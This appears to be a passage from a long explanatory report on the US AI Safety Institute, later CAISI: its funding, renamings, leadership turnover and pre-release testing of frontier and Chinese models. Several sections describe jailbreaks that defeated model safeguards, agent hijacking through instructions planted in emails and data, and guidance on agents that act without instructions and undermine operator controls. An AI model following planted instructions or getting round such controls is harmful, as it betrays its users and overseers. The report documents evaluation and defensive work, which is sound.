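2. Make a plan that says how much risk is acceptable and what the developer will do if a model exceeds it.
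3. Protect the weights from theft.
4. Measure the risk of misuse, including through red-teaming.
5. Release the model only once the risk is under control.
6. Watch for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Publish enough about all this for outsiders to judge it.

The order matters because a developer that sets its limits in the second step, before it has test results, will find it harder to explain away a bad result close to launch. But the guidance let developers choose their own limits, so two companies could follow all seven steps and one could still release a much more dangerous model than the other.

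The sixth step was a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they cannot see what people do with a copy. The institute published a second draft on January 15, 2025 that paid more attention to open models and relied more on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or an older model.

Trump revoked Biden's order five days later, so the reporting duty ended while the guidance meant to support it was still a draft.

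### Money and staff

| Fiscal year | What the president requested | What the office received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing, because the request came before the institute existed | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | Just under $50 million | Roughly the 2024 level, under a stopgap law covering the full year |
| 2026 | A cut to NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |

Because the wording is "up to $10 million," NIST may spend less. The loan, also $10 million, comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. Transformer says the center is spreading the loan over two years. That brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

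For 2025, the Biden administration asked for nearly five times what Congress had given the institute. This request is the best evidence of what Biden's officials thought the institute's work would cost, but Congress provided no increase. Funding was therefore low before Trump returned, and Congress was partly responsible.

Staff numbers for each year are harder to establish. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people, and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Hiring is limited both by money and by competition from frontier companies, which want the same people the center most needs and can pay experienced researchers several times a federal salary.

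### From US AISI to CAISI

Kelly left in early February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Days after she left, Vice President JD Vance took a delegation to an AI summit in Paris, where he complained about "hand-wringing" over safety. Nobody from the institute went with him, although the institute was the government's main link to other countries' safety institutes.

A larger threat came that month from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which was pushing agencies to dismiss recent hires. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period when they are easy to fire. The institute was barely a year old, so almost everyone there was at risk. According to early reports, NIST was preparing to lay off about 500 people, which would have emptied the institute. In the end NIST dismissed far fewer, and Axios' *Scoop*, published in May 2025, describes the institute as having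 narrowly escaped.

In the same report, Axios said that the administration was about to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety," the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified in the name of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was wrong as a description of the institute, which had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone. The list of tasks later in the statement gives a better idea of what he changed.

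| Subject | Mandate in 2023–24 | Mandate from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidance | Safety practices and testing methods | Best practices for security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with security in place of safety |
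| AI-generated content | Standards for labeling and authenticating it | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess their abilities, their spread, and possible backdoors or foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Joint safety research with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance in standards | Redirected |
| Other agencies | Coordinate on testing | Coordinate with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |

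Some of the new language came from NSM-25, the memorandum Biden had issued eight months earlier. Lutnick made CAISI the government's main point of contact with industry for testing, which is almost the role the memorandum had given the institute. The emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical risks also matches the memorandum.

Read strictly, the word "demonstrable" would exclude any risk that nobody has yet shown in a test, including most scenarios in which a model escapes its developer's control. The center still went on to work on such scenarios. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices deal with AI agents that act without instructions and undermine the controls set by their operators. One recommended step is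 to confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks after the renaming, on July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Its authors used the center more than the renaming might have suggested, and gave it a part in most of the plan's work on testing:

- **National security risks.** CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers, drawing on other agencies for weapons and cyber expertise.
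- **Foreign models.** It was to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' systems used in the American economy, compare those systems with American ones, and study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions.
- **Help for other agencies.** It was to publish guidance so that agencies could run their own evaluations, and hold meetings at least twice a year for officials and researchers to compare methods.
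- **Research.** It was to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models reach their outputs, keeping them under control and making them harder to trick.
- **Incidents.** With the rest of NIST, it was to get AI failures included in the plans of the teams that respond to cyber attacks.

America's AI Action Plan told agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but it could not give CAISI money for this.

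Some of this has happened. NIST presents the October 2026 incident practices as progress on the last of these tasks. It also lists an agreement under which the center helps the General Services Administration, which buys much of the government's technology, evaluate AI products before agencies use them. This agreement may be the center's most promising source of influence, because companies that want federal customers have a reason to care about the evaluation results.

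### Gutted, or saved by a new name?

Observers disagreed about how much the institute's June 2025 renaming mattered. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw it as a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie wrote *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards. He thought the core mission had continued and credited support from lawmakers in both parties, industry and the public.

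MacKenzie was closer to the truth about the testing of frontier models. The voluntary agreements survived, much of the technical work continued, and Christiano stayed. "Safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, and an office with "standards" in its title was easier for a Republican secretary to defend.

Carvao's reading fits the rest of the mandate better, since it no longer included individual rights or any responsibility to the public for AI-generated fakes. *Wired* reported in March 2025, three months before the renaming, that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a new research agreement that omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". NIST later described the consortium's focus as AI innovation and adoption. A researcher who had joined to study discrimination in hiring software had good reason to feel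 the mission was gone.

The institute's international work also changed, though less than it appears on paper. American officials had always wanted foreign rules that suited American companies, and Kelly had talked to allies about a level playing field. This had been one of several aims, and Lutnick made it the stated purpose.

In 2026, White House officials took a direct interest in who ran the center and what it published, a problem that neither reading had accounted for.

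### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. The administration was still feuding with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

Accounts of his removal differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's version, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a *Washington Post* report that he had to resign once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The *Post*'s version is more believable, because the department never said what had changed in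 a matter of days and his employment history was no secret.

If a link to Anthropic was the problem, officials were inconsistent. Christiano kept his job at the institute, though he had been a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board until he joined in 2024. The difference may be that Burns was to run the center and had recently come from Anthropic. Very few people know how to test frontier models and have never worked with a frontier company.

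His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April announcement did not suggest this. In it, a spokesman introduced Fall as the center's next director and praised the scientific leadership he would bring.

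Arvind Raman, an engineer from Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November, so Raman was still running both the center and NIST.

Testing is voluntary, so the director has to persuade company leaders to hand over models early. The director also argues for the findings in front of other officials. Turnover among directors does the most harm to this work, because little of the technical work depends on the director.

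### The halt in published assessments

In May 2026, the White House gave the first sign that it wanted a say in what the center made public. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by the following Monday. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished the executive order on reviewing new models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report.

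In June, after Trump had signed that order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, though the center kept testing. The *Journal* reported that some officials resented Cairncross's growing role and thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The president's new national security memorandum, NSPM-11, listed security officials in a section on AI threats and left the center out.

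The argument for some secrecy is sensible, because attackers could use a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws to choose a model and decide what to try. But the center had published assessments before, and a short public summary can leave out the dangerous details. The center cannot block anything, so publication was also one of its few ways to pressure companies, which may ignore a private warning more easily than a public one.

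The halt was partial. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the instruction to stop. The center has also continued to issue general guidance, including a draft on how to measure uplift that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press report that the center has stopped publishing its research is therefore slightly overstated, although public information about the models Americans use most has largely disappeared.

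Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. OpenAI had already called for the center to have more money and responsibility. A friendly, voluntary tester suits a developer like OpenAI better than a security agency that might hold up a release. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any office could slow the industry.

### A new name and a line to the White House

After Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Almost nothing else changed. The six tasks on NIST's page are those Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits.

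Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center have recently had to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not identify. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the wider trend of treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also argued that officials should explain such important decisions in public.

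Others see an opportunity, because an office close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June lends some support to this argument, since the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the people with direct access to Trump. The center's distance from the White House had kept its findings out of the discussion and had not protected it.

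The center also had limited independence to lose. Its director has no fixed term, and it has neither a separate budget line protected from department cuts nor a legal right to publish. White House officials had removed Burns and stopped the assessments before anyone reported the new arrangement. The informal reporting line mostly reflects control they already had.

Still, it has taken a bad form. If the center formally advised the president, Congress could ask what it had recommended and whether anyone had listened. An informal line leaves no such record, and staff may not know whose instructions to follow when the White House and the NIST director disagree. The hoped-for benefits have not appeared either. As of November, the center's funding was still $10 million, it had no permanent director, and it had fewer public results than a year earlier.

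Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role remains for government testing when the administration has encouraged the largest companies to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside auditors. One answer is that companies can limit an auditor's access or replace it with a more agreeable one. They can also turn the center away, but they cannot replace it with another government tester. This answer holds only if the center is willing to report findings that companies and the White House would prefer not to hear.

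### The bills to put the center into law

Several members of Congress want to establish the center in law so that a future president could not abolish it with an announcement. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, and Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced a new one on February 26, 2026. MeriTalk says the new bill would make NIST develop red-teaming capabilities and standards for watermarking and detecting synthetic content, which would restore one of the tasks dropped in 2025. The bill would also make it easier for agencies to hire technical AI experts.

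The House version went further. On June 25 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI. The bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

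Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer attributes the low figure to a procedural rule that barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many specialists the center could hire.

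The bill would at most double the center's current funding from Congress, and it could leave that funding unchanged because Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Even so, a statute would help with hiring, because people are more willing to join an office that will probably exist in three years. It would do less to prevent interference, because a president could still choose the director, and an administration could still keep findings private unless the statute required it to publish them.

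#### Moving it out of NIST

Obernolte's bill also calls for a study of whether the center should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan released on June 4, would move the center without waiting for a study. Under that draft, the center would receive $100 million and license the private organizations that audit frontier developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

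Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department. The argument is that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product.

Moving the center to a security department would give its testers better access to secrets and perhaps to senior officials. But companies would be giving unreleased models to a department with its own military or intelligence uses for them, and the public would probably learn even less. Moving the center up within Commerce would keep it civilian and remove one layer of management. Giving it the power to license auditors would change it more, since companies trusted NIST partly because it had no such power.

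The Gottheimer and Lawler bill on mandatory reviews would keep the center in the Commerce Department but give the main role to the NSA, under regulations written by Commerce. MeriTalk says release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, a power nobody has proposed for CAISI.

#### After the November 2026 elections

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that those sent to the Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte said then that the pieces could be combined for a vote in December. The most disputed part of the original draft would override many state AI laws for three years, and a combined bill that included it would lose many Democratic votes.

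Democrats then won both houses. Lau and colleagues give their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again with new committee leaders. House Democrats have not decided whether a special panel or the existing committees will handle AI, which would affect who controls the center's bill.

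The center's prospects in the new Congress are fairly good, since members of both parties already support it and the incoming majority wants to investigate the administration's handling of AI, but Trump could veto a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, and suggests that the outgoing Congress is more likely to act on chip exports.

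## How the institute tested frontier models and what it found

By May 2026, the institute had signed testing agreements with five American developers and completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published only a few. The most detailed published accounts cover two models from late 2024. Newer models score far higher, but these accounts are still the best evidence of how a government test works.

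### The agreements with developers

On August 29, 2024, US AISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not mention any duty to delay a release until testing finished or to act on the findings.

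Two months later, in NSM-25, Biden told the institute to pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models within 180 days, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*. The institute had already tested one. The instruction gave the work presidential backing, but companies could still refuse to take part.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI as well. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do, even if the public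 version would refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. Meta was not part of either announcement.

Developers can still refuse testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The American center also needs developers' consent.

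### One test from start to finish

Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, it gave the American and British institutes access to the model for a limited period. Each institute ran its own tests, which they describe in a joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Together, the tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

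For many of the tests, staff ran the model as an agent, which means they connected it to software tools and let it take a series of steps toward a goal. A typical cyber task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player has to get into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. An attempt went like this:

1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps.
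2. The model replied with some reasoning and a command.
3. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeated until the model submitted the right answer or ran out of steps. In its cyber tests, US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt.

The staff worked hard to ensure that a failure reflected the model's limits and not a fault in the setup. Before running the full set of tasks, they ran a practice set, read the results and fixed any prompts or tools that were getting in the way. A few faults still got through. In the British cyber tests, the model sometimes found the hidden text but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so staff had to look for those cases and count them as correct.

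US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every cyber challenge. Its main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. US AISI used this score because an attacker can often tell when an attack has failed and try again. Pass@1 is the average success rate for a single attempt. If a model solves one challenge in all ten attempts and another in only one, its Pass@10 for the pair is 100%, but its Pass@1 is 55%.

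The institutes ran many of the same tests on publicly available models: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model does no better than those, its release probably adds little danger. Staff had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which could exaggerate the new model's lead over OpenAI's models. They accepted this because they were looking for dangerous improvements and would rather overestimate than underestimate them.

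Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test, but the institutes did not publish their results until November 19, four weeks after the model came out. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings at all.

If the testers had found a serious danger, they could have told Anthropic and warned other agencies, but they had no power to delay the release. They also had not set a score at which a model would count as too dangerous. They warned readers not to use the results to judge whether the model was safe to release.

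### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024

The institutes repeated the exercise with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering and released on December 5, 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the results in a second technical report. The main figures also appear in NIST's summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

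| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, technical non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine learning tasks (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
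| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary of findings but 36% in its detailed results. NIST's summary also gives 36%.

#### Cyber

Many of the differences in cyber scores amount to one or two challenges. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, so the gap between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge. UK AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Only 14 were at apprentice level, requiring the skills of someone with one to three years in the field. Sonnet solved five of those and the best reference model solved four.

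Scores from such small samples are unstable, as Sonnet's results show. The upgraded Sonnet scored 46% at apprentice level when UK AISI used it as a reference model for o1, ten points higher than in the first report. By then the set had 13 challenges at that level, so Sonnet solved six.

The clearest improvement in either report was o1's result on Cybench. It solved 18 challenges, including every one that any reference model had solved and three more in cryptography. Experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of its attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. No model in either report solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

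UK AISI also tested how much human help Sonnet would need with tasks it had failed. In one harder challenge, Sonnet consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with hints. This kind of test is a better measure of a model's usefulness to an attacker than a pass rate, because real attackers can work alongside a model and supply the knowledge it lacks.

#### Biology and software

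US AISI tested biology skills with about 1,170 multiple-choice questions on practical lab work from LAB-Bench, a public test. Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software. It matched them at reading tables and was well behind on cloning, lab procedures and scientific figures. OpenAI's o1 performed roughly as well as the best reference models, and it too did better with the software.

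The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the biology and safeguard results alarming in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The biology results alone do not justify alarm, because the questions tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons, and picking an answer from a list is much easier than getting an experiment to work. US AISI suggested that a better test would have people carry out lab tasks with a model's help.

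The software tests were meant partly to show whether a model could speed up AI development. US AISI gave Sonnet nine machine learning problems, scoring the starting solution as 0% and the best human result as 100%. The model averaged 57%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the earlier Sonnet. On two harder British machine learning tasks, it succeeded once in 20 attempts.

#### Safeguards

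The most worrying results were about Sonnet's safeguards. UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unmodified jailbreak it had written for the earlier version. The new model complied with 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first try, and with 98% within five tries. A simple template aimed at agents raised compliance from 13% to 84% on a separate set of tasks. US AISI also found that publicly available jailbreaks got around the safeguards in most cases. Both institutes said these results were consistent with earlier research on other models.

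Anthropic released the model anyway. That decision was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now, because the same tests suggested that Sonnet could add little to what an attacker could do with existing models. Releasing a more capable model with equally weak safeguards would be much riskier.

The institutes reported no safeguard tests for o1, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff changed their setup to help it recover from errors, then reran the full set of tests. They cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. These problems may partly explain why o1 scored 50% on software engineering, well below Sonnet's 67%.

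#### How far models have moved since

In a later CAISI evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, though the methods differed. By mid-2026, evaluators needed much harder tests. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The leading models also turned about half of 41 recent flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into attacks that could run an attacker's code, the most serious outcome on that test.

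The late 2024 results therefore say almost nothing about the danger of current models.

### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

After Trump's AI Action Plan tasked CAISI with assessing foreign models, most of its published evaluations covered Chinese ones. CAISI could download open-weight models, so it did not need agreements with their developers. But by the time CAISI can download such a model, the developer cannot recall it.

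#### DeepSeek in 2025

On September 30, 2025, the center published its first large assessment, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The assessment compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. These included public tests and private ones CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

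The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

The security gap was larger. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A year earlier, US AISI had found that an American model also complied with most malicious requests under publicly available jailbreaks. The two tests used different methods, but the results suggest that the American lead in safeguards was fairly new. Jailbreak resistance also offers less protection in an open-weight model, because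 a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so these flaws could affect many people.

#### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, the same as V3.1 and far below GPT-5. It came much closer to GPT-5 in mathematics and science, and scored higher on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%.

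The model's censorship depended on the language of the question. On CAISI's test, it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. Few people were using the model, which after a month had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had after the same time.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

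In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models that were about two months old.

To get a single number from many tests, CAISI borrowed a method from exam research. It treats AI models as students and test tasks as questions, then estimates a capability level for each model and a difficulty level for each task. The probability of success depends on the difference between the two:

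probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the leading American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale, the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task, or about a 93% chance if DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

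| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |

The eight-month figure averages very different gaps across five subjects, which CAISI weighted equally. Mathematics, where both models scored close to perfect, therefore counted as much as cyber attacks, where GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many challenges as DeepSeek's model. A security official would probably care more about the cyber result, although CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score there from a subset of the tasks.

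CAISI's explanation for the disagreement with DeepSeek is plausible. DeepSeek's model did well on the benchmarks the company chose for its own report. It did worse on PortBench, which CAISI had built and kept private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that few outsiders had seen. Developers can train for public tests, even without meaning to, so private tests are one of the more useful things a government center can provide. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

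#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The center continued to assess Chinese models after the June 2026 halt in publication. Besides its assessment of GLM-5.2, it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company planned to release the weights.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven. It could not turn any of the 41 browser flaws into an attack that ran the attacker's code.

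The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route through it, so the result is weaker evidence about well-defended networks. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited the tests the evaluators could run, and they based their overall cyber estimate on a single benchmark.

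### Testing or trade promotion?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek assessment as a victory for American industry. He said it compared "American vs. adversary AI", that American AI "dominates", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the "adversary" label.

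CAISI's staff were much more careful than Lutnick. They called the findings preliminary, acknowledged limits in their methods and said the report did not show that any model was better overall, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This is a fair objection to calling the models an adversary's weapon, but it doesn't rebut the finding that outsiders could easily trick them. That weakness matters to a company that wants to connect a DeepSeek model to its email, whatever DeepSeek intended.

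Foreign models need testing because American businesses use them, their developers have no agreement with CAISI, and few customers can run 19 benchmarks themselves. A supporter quoted by Axios said the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert.

The best evidence that CAISI was honest in its measurements is that its later assessments include results favorable to Chinese models, which an office that only wanted to promote American products would probably have left out. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, although its 2025 assessment had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. It has also reported that GLM-5.2 strongly resisted one kind of attack.

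The center's choice of what to publish is harder to defend. Its assessments of Chinese models include American models for comparison, but it has not published a full report devoted to an American model since 2024.

### How easily outsiders can hijack an agent

An agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers. If one of those messages contains instructions for the agent, it may follow them and abandon the user's task. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user has done nothing wrong and may not know it has happened.

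In the basic test, evaluators give an agent a harmless job in a simulated workplace, plant a malicious instruction in the data it will read, and count how often it carries out that instruction. US AISI described its early work of this kind in January 2025. It used a public test called AgentDojo and an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The attacks that came with AgentDojo understated the agent's vulnerability. The strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest of the new attacks that experts from the two institutes developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. When evaluators tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

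The DeepSeek evaluation used similar tests. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and NIST reports that it is probably more resistant than other open-weight models. But the AgentDojo work is a good reason to be cautious about a score of zero on known attacks. In March 2026, NIST repeated that security tests have to keep adapting. A fixed test gets easier to pass over time, while attackers keep looking for new methods.

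### The DualChem benchmark

In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a research partnership with the center that began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize and refuse. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

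Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use for a question. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem was meant partly to measure uplift for novices, but it does so only indirectly, since a correct answer is not much use to someone who cannot put it into practice. A proper test would give similar people the same task with and without a model and compare their results. Scale also sells testing services and hopes to build more benchmarks for the government, so it has a commercial interest in presenting this one as a blueprint. Still, the result on refusals gives developers a specific problem to fix.

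### What the tests could establish, and whether they changed a release

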